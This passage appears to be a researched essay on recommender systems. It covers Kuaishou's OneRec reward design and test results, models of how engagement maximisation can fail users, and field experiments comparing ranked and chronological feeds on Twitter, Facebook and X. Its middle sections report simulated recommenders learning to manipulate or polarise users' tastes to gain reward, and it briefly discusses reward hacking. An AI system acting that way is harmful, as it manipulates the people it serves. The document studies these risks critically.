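The new reward depends on how long a user plays a video. Raw playing time would favour long videos, since one minute of a ten-minute video would score higher than all of a 30-second one. OneRec-V2 instead compares each playing time with the same user's playing times for past videos of similar length. If the user played eight of ten such videos for no longer than the new one, the new video scores 0.8. Videos with scores in the top quarter of a training batch get an advantage of +1, those the user marked as disliked get −1, and the rest do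 not affect training.

Training on direct feedback raises the logging-policy problem again. Three quarters of the traffic still came from the older system, and the team could not recover that system's probabilities, just as YouTube's researchers had no record of their logging policy's probabilities. For those videos, the team set the importance ratio to 1, so it made no correction for the older system's preferences. The team also changed the update for dislikes. If the model gives a disliked video's token a probability of 0.1%, the usual gradient scales with 1/0.001, or 1,000, although the probability is already close to zero. The new version scales with 1/0.999, or about 1.

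Live results from OneRec are evidence that logs from another recommender are of limited use for training. When the team trained OneRec only on videos chosen by the older system, app stay time on Kuaishou rose by 0.17%, but comments fell by 5.0% and videos viewed by 0.9%. When they included videos chosen by OneRec itself and used about the same amount of training data, app stay time rose by 0.23%, comments by 6.4% and videos viewed by 0.7%.

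The team then compared the reward model, direct feedback and a mixture of the two. Each figure is a change from the first OneRec and includes the effect of a new network design, so only the differences between columns reflect the choice of reward.

| Measure | Reward model | User feedback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| App stay time, Kuaishou | +0.27% | +0.30% | +0.28% |
| App stay time, Kuaishou Lite | +0.16% | +0.21% | +0.21% |
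| Likes, Kuaishou | +6.6% | +2.4% | +7.0% |
| Comments, Kuaishou | +15.5% | +0.9% | +8.8% |
| Comments, Kuaishou Lite | +11.3% | +4.0% | +7.0% |

The team concludes that direct feedback favours app stay time while the reward model favours likes and comments. The claim about likes and comments is well supported, but the differences in app stay time are at most 0.05 percentage points, too small to mean much. An earlier test of user feedback, with what the team describes as the same settings, gave 0.23% on Kuaishou and 0.35% on Kuaishou Lite, so repeating the test changed the result more than changing the reward did.

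The comparison also doesn't show that the reward model was being hacked. Real users liked and commented more when the policy trained on the reward model, which is what a model built from likes and comments should achieve. Direct feedback does remove one source of error, because a policy rewarded for recorded playing time can't exploit a mistaken prediction of it. It doesn't help if people play some videos for a long time and wish they hadn't. The team's weaker claim, that user feedback mitigates reward hacking, is safer than its claim elsewhere that feedback avoids it.

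### Return visits as a reward

Kuaishou also measures whether people keep coming back, with a metric it calls seven-day lifetime. The complete OneRec system raised this by 0.05% and 0.08% on the two apps, and OneRec-V2 raised it by a further 0.07% and 0.03%. Kuaishou treats 0.01% as significant on this measure. But neither system trains on return visits. The OneRec-V2 team acknowledges that its reward relies on rules linking short-term playing time to long-term value, and leaves optimising long-term value directly to future work.

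One difficulty is that the reward can come long after the recommendation. Suppose someone watches 100 videos and returns the next day, and the system gives a reward for the return after the last video. At the first video, that reward counts for about 0.003% of its value with γ = 0.9 and 37% with γ = 0.99, but the higher γ also lets errors in value estimates build up much further, as they do in Q-learning. It is also hard to tell from a single return which of the 100 videos helped, and most regular users would have come back anyway. Playing time has faults, but it is far easier to learn from because it is available for every video within seconds.

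### What a tenth of a percent is worth

The two Kuaishou feeds have 400 million daily users. If each spent an hour a day in the app, a gain of 0.25% would add only nine seconds per person, which nobody would notice, but a million hours a day in total. If the app shows advertisements at a steady rate, it could sell about 0.25% more of them at little extra cost. A company that makes several such improvements a year can grow noticeably from them. Gains can be much larger where the older system was weaker. In Kuaishou's service for local businesses, OneRec raised the value of sales by 21%, though that is the effect of the whole system and not of reinforcement learning alone.

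All these results come from a company testing its own product on measures it chose. The main OneRec tests lasted one week, and the team reports significance thresholds but no margins of error. None of the measures is based on asking users whether their time was well spent.

Some harms also affect people whom the test's main measures don't cover. When the team sent all the requests from 1% of users to OneRec-V2, app stay time rose by 0.41% and 0.96% compared with the first OneRec, but views of newly uploaded videos fell by 44.7% and 36.7%. The other 99% of users were still giving new videos an audience during the test. If everyone had the new system, many creators' first videos might get hardly any views, and some creators would presumably stop making them. A test on 1% of users can't measure that loss. The team describes the fall in views as a critical challenge.

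## Why might maximising engagement fail users or change them?

Kuaishou's tests recorded how long people stayed in its apps, not whether they were glad to have stayed. Critics of engagement rewards make two arguments. The first is that people often do things they don't really want to do, so clicks and time spent don't accurately measure what they value. The second is that a system that counts rewards over many steps can get more reward by changing what people want. Since clicks can mislead even when tastes are fixed, and a system can change tastes even when clicks accurately reflect them, a remedy for one problem may not fix the other.

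### When more use means less benefit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a party guest who absent-mindedly eats most of a bowl of crisps. A host who concludes that the guest loves crisps will refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping the host will take it away.

Their model gives each user two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen. With probability p it wants another, and the user carries on without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. It gains v from each item but gives up W, the value of doing something else. After each item, it has had enough with probability 1 − q. If the user opens the app at all, the averages are

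session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each formula covers the items that the reflective self wants. The second covers the items the user watches after that, which bring no benefit and a loss of W each. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

Suppose v = 2 and W = 1, and the reflective self wants five videos on average (q = 0.8).

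| Videos on offer | p | q | Session length | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Much more moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

A platform that records only session length can't distinguish the last two rows. If p rises any further in the fourth row, the user is better off not visiting, and use drops from ten videos to none. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only p, the value that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no benefit. The model explains why a heavy user might suddenly quit "cold turkey".

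Moreish content isn't always bad in this model, because videos that are hard to stop watching may also be more valuable. If a video's value, v, rises with its moreishness, p, so that v = 2 + 0.8p, the benefit climbs from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to zero at a p of about 0.9. Sessions get longer throughout. The platform in the model is trying to make its users happy, but it fails because it treats their behaviour as their preference. The model's main philosophical weakness is that it defines benefit by what the reflective self values. Someone who enjoyed an evening of silly videos may not accept that the self who regrets it the next day is the real one.

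*Engagement Maximization* (2022) reaches a similar result without assuming that users have an impulsive self. Its user is fully rational and wants information to make decisions, but can process it only at a limited rate. A provider that maximises this user's attention leaves them no better off than if they had received no information.

Users who understand the conflict can try to retrain the algorithm, but they have to turn down some content they would otherwise have consumed. In an example from *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), someone wants calm music while working but lets another kind play for longer once it has started. Suppose they listen to six songs per session when the music is calm and ten when it is the other kind. An algorithm that maximises listening will keep choosing the other kind until the listener refuses it more than 40% of the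 time, which brings its average below six songs.

Some evidence suggests that real people experience this conflict. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophy paper, cites an experiment on digital addiction in which 78% of participants set binding limits on their own use and kept them into the final weeks. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) describes a way to measure the conflict in young adults. Participants scroll through a mock feed of eight posts for one minute, then divide ten coins among similar posts according to what they would like in an ideal feed. Those who engage with low-quality news but give that category one coin or none are counted as having a conflict. However, the coins may partly reflect what people think they ought to like.

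### How changing a user can pay

The second argument needs no inner conflict. Suppose that neutral items earn a reward of 0.5 at every step. A provocative item earns only 0.3 at first, but it shifts the user's tastes, and provocative items then earn 0.8 at every later step. With a discount factor of γ, the two policies earn

neutral: 0.5 / (1 − γ)

provocative: 0.3 + 0.8γ / (1 − γ).

The provocative policy wins whenever γ exceeds 0.4. At γ = 0 it loses 0.3 to 0.5, and at γ = 0.9 it wins 7.5 to 5. The algorithm can learn this policy without any concept of taste or provocation, because it only has to detect that one kind of item tends to come before high-reward steps. Value functions are designed to capture such patterns.

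Tastes rarely change after a single item, and a slower change requires a longer horizon. If a user must see ten provocative items, each with a reward of 0.3, before the reward rises, showing them increases the total discounted reward only if γ exceeds 0.91. With a hundred items, γ must exceed 0.99. The shopping papers' discount factor of 0.5 is too low to reward a slow change of taste. YouTube's REINFORCE system counted only the next 4 to 10 hours, and neither X's formula nor OneRec's reward adds up rewards from later steps. The incentive to change users' tastes matters most in systems that optimise retention over weeks or months.

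Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove a general version of this result. In their model, a user has one of two sets of tastes, and the system can cause a one-way change from the first to the second. If the system can earn a higher average reward after the change than is possible without it, every optimal policy causes the change once the horizon is long enough.

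Shortening the horizon doesn't remove every such incentive. Clickbait gets a click now but erodes the user's trust later, so a system with a short horizon will recommend it, while one with a longer horizon may not. Carroll, Foote and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

### What simulated recommenders learned to do

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that a recommender can become more accurate either by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict, which it can do by changing their interests or driving some of them away. Suppose half of a news site's visitors click 60% of the time and the other half 20%. If the second half leaves, the average click rate rises from 40% to 60% even though the recommendations haven't improved.

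The first experiment tested whether learning algorithms meant to maximise only immediate reward actually do so. In each round, one action added 0.5 to the current reward but took 1 from the next. A learner with a discount factor of zero should always choose that action, and a simple policy-gradient learner did. Population-based training runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, learners trained this way often gave up the immediate reward, because the selection favoured those that had done well over several rounds.

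Q-learning with a discount factor of zero also failed in three of five runs, even without this selection. It mostly repeated its previous action, so it credited the benefits of that action to the current one. Setting the discount factor to zero therefore doesn't guarantee a short-sighted system.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender. Its simulated users became more interested in whatever topic appeared at the top, and they used the service more if they liked what they saw. Over 20 runs, population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. Among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, it caused more change than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. The researchers tried moving each recommender to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that it could not benefit from changes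 it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

Companies do something similar to population-based training when they run several versions of a recommender for weeks and keep the winner. If one version wins because it has changed its users, the company will keep it even though each version was trained only to predict the next click. Krueger and colleagues did not test this, but their results make it plausible.

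In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) tested whether a Q-learning recommender would learn to polarise users. They use "user tampering" to mean influencing users' opinions to earn more engagement later. Their recommender made 30 recommendations in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. They trained it on five simulated users. The "strong left" user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance for each of the other two types. Whenever left- or right-wing users saw an article from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on articles from their own side rose, up to a limit of 75%. The researchers based this simplified rule on evidence that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

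With left-wing users, the trained policy spent most of the first quarter of the session inferring their preferences. In the second quarter it mainly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. It then switched to left-wing articles for the second half, when users were more likely to click on them. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and simply showed centrist articles to the centrist user. The same pattern appeared with users it had not been trained on.

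A much simpler policy earned similar rewards. It chose sources at random for the first third of the session and then kept to the one with the best results. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because the algorithm repeatedly settled on the harmful policy when a safer one would have done about as well. The similar rewards also suggest that the incentive to polarise was weak in this simulation. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the random recommendations would have polarised users a little too.

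### Penalising the shift

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to predict, before a policy is released, how it would change users' tastes. They train a user model on logs to infer each user's current tastes from their choices, then simulate how those tastes would develop under a new policy. They score the items users choose by their tastes at the time, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations, as a stand-in for "natural" change. To penalise shifts in taste, they train the policy to maximise the sum of the three scores instead of the first alone.

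The researchers tested this on simulated users whose tastes drifted towards those they expected the feed to satisfy. Users with certain tastes were more predictable and engaged more, so a recommender could increase engagement by moving users towards those tastes. The table shows the results when the researchers knew exactly how users' tastes changed.

| Score | Short-sighted | Reinforcement learning | Short-sighted, penalised | Reinforcement learning, penalised |
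|---|---|---|---|---|
| By current tastes (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| By original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| By "natural" tastes | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning produced the most engagement, but its users ended up choosing items that were worth nothing by their original tastes. The penalty raised the sum from 6.33 to 16.05, though some rise was to be expected because the penalised policy was trained to maximise that sum. Engagement fell by 30%, which the paper calls a "slight expense". A company like Kuaishou, which treats a 0.1% change in stay time as significant, would probably consider that a large loss.

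In practice a team would have to rely on the learned user model. The model ranked the unpenalised and penalised policies correctly, but it estimated the unpenalised policy's sum at 8.91 instead of 6.33, so it underestimated the harm. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues acknowledge that real tastes depend on beliefs about the world, and that capturing this might take far more data.

### Ignoring reward that comes through changed tastes

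A different remedy lets users' tastes change but removes the system's incentive to change them. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) calculate each action's return as if the user's tastes had followed some default course, such as staying fixed or developing as they would under random recommendations.

In the worked example, with tastes held at their starting point, provocative items yield a reward of 0.3 at every step. At γ = 0.9 their discounted total is 3, compared with 5 for neutral items, and it is lower than the neutral total at every other discount factor too. If a user comes to like provocative items for some outside reason, the system can take the new tastes as its starting point and show more of those items, but it gains nothing by changing the user's tastes itself.

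Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a version of Krueger and colleagues' news simulation. Users' tastes drifted less than under ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and training took less than 15% longer. But tastes still drifted, even with random recommendations, because the simulated users always became more interested in what they saw. Accurate recommendations repeated the same topics, which increased the drift even though the system had no incentive to cause it. The method therefore protects users only if their tastes are unlikely to change for the worse by accident.

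It also requires knowing what a user would have clicked on if their tastes had developed differently. Experiments alone can't establish this beyond a single step, so designers have to rely on a user model and its assumptions.

### Which changes are welcome?

Suppose the 0.3 items in the worked example are jazz recordings instead of provocative posts, and a listener finds them difficult at first but later loves them. The arithmetic is the same. A system that ignores reward gained by changing tastes would have no incentive to introduce anyone to jazz, and a penalty for moving users away from their original tastes would discourage doing so.

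Carroll, Foote and colleagues conclude that the mathematics of a problem may not show which changes to a user are legitimate. In their example, Bob dislikes conspiracy videos but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. Showing him the first video gives a reward of −100, and each later one gives 100. If the system adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment, converting him increases the total reward once it plans more than two steps ahead. Judging everything by Bob's initial tastes avoids this, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the system, the same rule favours keeping him one, even if he begins to have doubts.

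In a comparison of eight such objectives, each either could encourage unwanted influence or was too cautious to be practical. One objective proposed in the same paper allows a policy only if the user would prefer it to doing nothing under every set of tastes they could come to have. In Bob's case, the only policy it allows is doing nothing.

Another approach is to ask how the change came about. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that people have preferences about what changes their preferences. They generally welcome changes they start themselves by gaining knowledge or experience, but not changes someone else deliberately causes without their permission. By this distinction, a listener who asked to explore jazz would be in a different position from Bob. Click logs don't show which kinds of change a user welcomes,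 so the platform would have to ask.

People need more than exposure to learn what they like. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?* (2026), a theoretical paper, models consumers who infer their preferences from past experience. If two things always come together, a consumer can't tell which of them they enjoy. Someone whose feed always pairs camping advice with angry commentary could keep watching for years and never discover that they like only the advice.

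### Does this happen to real users?

Krueger, Kasirzadeh, Carroll, Farquhar and their colleagues all used simulated users, whose tastes responded to recommendations according to rules the researchers wrote. The experiments show that learning algorithms can exploit such rules, but they don't show that real people's tastes change in the same way.

Evidence from real people is more limited. In the laboratory study *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), recommendation cues shifted listeners' ratings of songs. When the cue was "dislike", listeners rated the same songs 0.255 points lower on a scale from 1 to 9 if the system was 80% accurate rather than 20% accurate. This difference appeared only after the researchers adjusted for differences between songs, and "like" cues produced no such difference. The effect was also small, and because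 listeners rated songs they had just heard, it does not show a lasting change in taste.

Deployed systems provide more direct evidence that changing users' behaviour can increase engagement. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes an audio recommender designed to form listening habits. The recommender combines the chance that a user will try an item with a prediction of how strongly they will stick to it, and repeated A/B tests showed that it increased engagement with the app. The designers believe that such habits contribute to satisfaction. They may be right, since a listener who finds a favourite podcast has gained something, but an increase in engagement doesn't show whether users welcome the habit.

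A lasting change in behaviour doesn't prove a change of taste. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a randomised field experiment in which a temporary campaign promoting celebrity content had lasting effects on engagement. The paper attributes these effects to the recommender learning more about users' existing interests from their responses. The researchers could not observe those interests directly, so they used each person's recommendations from before the experiment as a stand-in.

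*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) examined Amazon's book recommendations using "Barrier-to-Exit", a measure of how hard a system makes it for users to change their preferences. The measure rose over time among more than 50,000 users. However, its calculation selects an unrepresentative group of customers, and the study could not compare them with similar people who had used a different recommender.

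Some researchers object to blaming long horizons, because short-sighted systems shift tastes too. Short-sighted systems did this in simulations by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, and ordinary retraining is enough to cause it. In the worked example, a short-sighted system prefers neutral items for new users, but suppose it shows a provocative one 1% of the time as an experiment. Each provocative item permanently shifts one user's tastes, and the retrained system then gives that user more of the same. After 100 steps, 63% of users will have shifted, even though the system never plans ahead. A long horizon also trains the system to seek out the shifts that yield the most reward, so removing it solves only part of the problem.

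Another objection is that platforms lose the users they annoy, so a system that values retention should treat people well. Facebook's two-year test of weaker content filters, which ended with less activity, supports this. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) adds evidence from a platform's occasional users, about 4% of whom went on to use it more heavily for a sustained period. Saving items and engaging deeply with varied content predicted this change. Several shallower signals also predicted it, but only because those users had seen more items. With the number of items seen held constant, these signals were associated with a lower chance of the change. These are correlations, so they don't show that encouraging people to save items would make them stay.

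The risk of losing users only loosely limits how far a recommender can fail or change them. In the two-selves model, people keep coming back as long as a visit is worth slightly more than nothing, so the benefit can fall from 5 almost to 0 before anyone leaves. In the worked example with γ = 0.9, the provocative policy still earns a higher return unless the first provocative item drives away more than about 35% of users. Those who stay are not annoyed, because the recommendations are better than before when judged by their new tastes.

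## What does engagement ranking do to what people see and believe?

Researchers have studied how engagement ranking affects real rather than simulated people by comparing feeds ranked by predicted engagement with chronological feeds, which show the newest posts first. Most of this work concerns American politics.

### What Twitter's ranking selected

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 American users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. They also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed together in random order and judged what each author felt, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted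 to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged whether the tweet attacked their out-group (for a Democrat, Republicans) and how it changed their view of each side.

This was an audit rather than a randomised experiment, because nobody's feed changed. But each person rated both sets, so differences between people can't explain the results. The table gives the average difference between the two feeds, in standard deviations of the chronological ratings.

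| Rating | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the out-group | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
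| Reader wants such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that the average ranked tweet was angrier than 68% of chronological ones. The figure would be 59% for a difference of 0.24. All the differences in the table remained statistically significant after Milli and colleagues corrected for testing 26 outcomes. The results were similar when GPT-4, a language model, rated the tweets in place of the readers.

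Readers of the ranked feed felt more of every emotion, including sadness and anxiety. The researchers had expected the feed to leave people happier and less angry, since platforms choose rankings partly by whether users come back.

Milli and colleagues conclude that the ranking does not cater to what users say they want. Their audit supports this well for political tweets, but across all topics people slightly preferred the ranked feed, so the audit only partly fits the two-selves model. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the ranked feed, but for political tweets that extra time didn't reflect a stated wish for more such tweets.

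The researchers also simulated a third feed, made up of the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of about twenty. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than the ranked ones, but the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other side and tweets attacking the reader's own side. The share of political tweets that attacked the out-group stayed about the same, and readers' views of the two sides did not differ significantly from those after the ranked feed. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets that did not attack the out-group, the simulated feed contained far fewer attacks and did not show people more of their own side. Both simulations had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them already selected by Twitter's ranking, so a platform with thousands of candidates might get different results.

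The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. They also gave their reactions immediately after reading each tweet, so it is unclear how long the drop in their view of the out-group lasted. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023) independently found in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* that the ranking amplified emotionally charged and toxic tweets, which strengthens the result about content. Neither audit can show whether months of such a feed change anyone's opinions.

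### Switching the ranking off on Facebook and Instagram

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on experiments around the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned consenting users to keep the usual ranked feed or receive a chronological one. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, and participants answered surveys before, during and after the election campaign.

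*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that people with a chronological feed spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, and liked, commented and reshared less. On Facebook, the share of content from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%, and the share from opposing sources fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. Content from sources with mixed or moderate audiences made up most of the difference. The chronological feed cut uncivil content by almost half but raised content from untrustworthy sources by more than two thirds. It also contained more political content, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023).

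Despite these changes, the researchers detected no significant effect on polarisation over policy issues, knowledge of the election or political participation, including whether people voted. They also detected no significant effect on affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other.

Two companion experiments had similar results. In one, the researchers removed all reshared posts, which reduced political news and content from untrustworthy sources. In the other, they cut exposure to like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on any of eight preregistered attitude measures.

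These null results have several possible explanations besides ranking having no effect on attitudes. Three months may have been too short. Participants' friends still had ranked feeds, which influenced what those friends saw and passed on. Some participants also shifted their time to other services. Iyer reports that time on TikTok rose by 36% (about two hours over the study) and time on YouTube by 20% (about six hours). Both services use recommenders, so the chronological group was still exposed to algorithmic selection.

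Meta's involvement was another concern. According to the University of Texas at Austin, the agreement allowed Meta to reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and gave the academics the final say over what they wrote. Michael Wagner, the professor who monitored the collaboration, judged the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

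### The dispute over Meta's emergency changes

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) object that the control group's ranked feed changed partway through the experiment. Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking during that time to limit misinformation about voter fraud, and Guess and colleagues did not report them.

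Bagchi and colleagues found, in a separate Meta dataset of views of news links, that the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% in the period from election day, 3 November, to 8 March. They argue that the emergency changes may explain a considerable part of the difference that Guess and colleagues reported.

Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological feed, or about 59 items for every 100. By a rough calculation, the emergency changes would explain between a fifth and nearly half of that difference. If they had removed 24% of such content from the ranked feed throughout the experiment, the ordinary ranking would have shown about 78 items (59/0.76). If they had removed it only after election day, a period that makes up 56% of the experiment, the ordinary ranking would have shown about 68. In both cases, the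 ordinary ranking would still have shown less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed.

This estimate is fragile. Bagchi and colleagues classified news outlets by their ratings for factual reporting, while Guess and colleagues counted posts from users with two or more reports against them. A surge of election rumours may also have hidden part of the changes' effect. The exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes are not public, so outsiders can't resolve this uncertainty.

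The dispute limits what we can conclude from the null result on attitudes. From November, the experiment compared a chronological feed with an emergency version of Facebook's ranked feed that was unusually clean. If Facebook's ordinary ranking polarises people more than the emergency version did, switching it off at another time might have had an effect that this experiment missed. Bagchi and colleagues measured only what people saw, so they give no evidence of such an effect.

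### Switching the ranking on at X

The Meta experiments only tested what happens when people who are used to a ranked feed lose it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested what happens when people who are used to a chronological feed get a ranked one. X let users choose between a ranked feed ("For you") and a chronological one ("Following"), so the researchers could run the experiment without the company's help. In July 2023 they randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample was the 4,965 people who completed the final survey.

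Before the experiment, 76% of participants had used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could study the effects of switching in both directions. Among the 1,206 who had used the chronological feed, they compared those who switched to the ranked feed with those who stayed. Among the 3,759 who had used the ranked feed, they compared those who switched to the chronological feed with those who stayed. The table shows participants' average answers at the end of the experiment.

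| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched ranking on | Stayed ranked | Switched ranking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues Republicans consider important | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Finds the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

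Switching the ranking on moved all three answers in a conservative direction, by 4.7 percentage points for priorities (95% interval 0.7 to 8.7), 5.5 for the Trump investigations (0.8 to 10.2) and 7.4 for Zelensky (1.8 to 13.0). These intervals are wide, so the true effects could be anything from trivial to substantial. To avoid relying on a few favourable questions, the researchers combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index, which rose by 0.12 standard deviations (0.04 to 0.21). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who switched would be more conservative than 55% of those who stayed.

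Switching the ranking off had no detectable effect on any of these answers, even though three times as many people took part in this half of the experiment as in the other. The index changed by 0.017 standard deviations. The reported p-value implies a 95% interval of about −0.03 to 0.06, which rules out a reversal as large as the 0.12 increase from switching the ranking on.

The table also suggests why there might be no quick reversal. After seven weeks, people who had switched the ranking on gave much the same answers as people who had been using it all along. One would expect this if the feed shifts opinions within weeks and the shift then persists. But the two groups had originally chosen different feeds, so the similarity could be partly a coincidence.

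The researchers found precise null effects on a combined measure of party identification and affective polarisation, and no significant change in wellbeing. The shift in views came from Republicans and Independents, while the views of Democrats, who made up 46% of the sample, hardly changed. However, the sample was too small to reliably test for differences between these groups.

### New follows that outlast the ranking

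Several hundred participants ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their chronological and ranked feeds. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the ranked one, while liberal posts made up 32.0% and 33.0%. The feeds differed more in which kinds of accounts appeared. Posts by news organisations fell from 26.7% of the chronological feed to 11.3% of the ranked one, while posts by political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3% and posts by entertainers rose from 42.4% to 51.6%.

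Gauthier and colleagues propose that people keep following the accounts they discover through the ranked feed. For example, someone might follow a conservative activist they had never heard of after the ranked feed shows them one of the activist's posts. If they later return to the chronological feed, they will still see the activist's posts, because that feed shows everyone they follow. Switching off the ranking stops its suggestions but doesn't undo the follows it has already prompted.

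The evidence for the first step is fairly good. The researchers obtained the follow lists of 2,387 participants. Among former users of the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who had switched the ranking on followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who had not (95% interval for the difference 0.5 to 7.0 points). They were no more likely to follow liberal accounts or news outlets. If both groups used a chronological feed after the experiment, the share of conservative posts would be 9.0 percentage points higher for those who had used the ranking (2.6 to 15.5). People who had switched the ranking off showed no significant change in the kinds of accounts they followed.

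It is less certain that the new follows changed people's opinions. Only 3.7 more people in every hundred followed a conservative account, while 7.4 more had a negative view of Zelensky. People who already followed conservatives may have added others, but new follows probably don't explain the whole shift. Posts that the ranking showed directly presumably contributed too. Researchers could test the effect of follows directly by removing the new ones for a random half of the participants and checking whether their opinions moved back.

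The asymmetry might instead reflect differences between the people in the two groups. People who choose a chronological feed have to change X's default setting, and they may want more control or respond differently to political content than people who keep the default. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match on age, education and other recorded traits, and the asymmetry remained. They acknowledge that this can't rule out unmeasured differences in personality.

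The same objection had come up when the Facebook results appeared. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, argued that by 2020 the platform had already steered many users into very large groups (Stars and Stripes, 2023). A chronological feed would still show them posts from those groups. Experiments in which people deactivate their accounts remove the followed accounts as well as the ranking, and their results are consistent with this objection. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 that reduced political polarisation. Another, in 2020, reduced reported votes for Trump, but not by enough to meet the researchers' preregistered threshold. This support is only indirect, because deactivation also removes friends, adverts and all the time spent on the platform.

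### Why the studies reach different answers

The results conflict less than their headlines suggest, and the experiments agree where they overlap most closely. Switching off the ranking on Facebook, Instagram or X had no detectable effect on political attitudes. Affective polarisation also did not change in the experiments on Meta's platforms and X.

| Study | Platform and period | Comparison | Attitude outcome | Result |
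|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Twitter, February 2023 | Ranked and chronological tweets, rated by the same people | View of each side just after reading | Worse view of the out-group |
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, late 2020 | Ranking switched off | Polarisation over three months | No detectable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, summer 2023 | Ranking switched off | Policy and current events after seven weeks | No detectable change |
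| Gauthier and colleagues | X, summer 2023 | Ranking switched on | Policy and current events after seven weeks | Conservative shift |

The choice of outcome probably explains much of the remaining difference. Someone can feel worse about the other party after reading an angry tweet without answering a general survey differently weeks later. Feelings about parties are also older and firmer than opinions about a recent criminal investigation. And polarisation measures can miss a shift in one direction. If everyone moved slightly to the right, Republicans would move closer to their party's line and Democrats would move away from theirs, so average polarisation might stay the same. Affective polarisation can change, however. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports that moving hostile posts up or down within X's ranked feed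 affected it.

The platforms also differ in how much political content they show. About half the posts in either feed on X were political, while links to political news made up only 3.9% of what American adults saw on Facebook during the 2020 study. The Facebook figure leaves out political posts without links, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a change in ranking affects much more political content on X.

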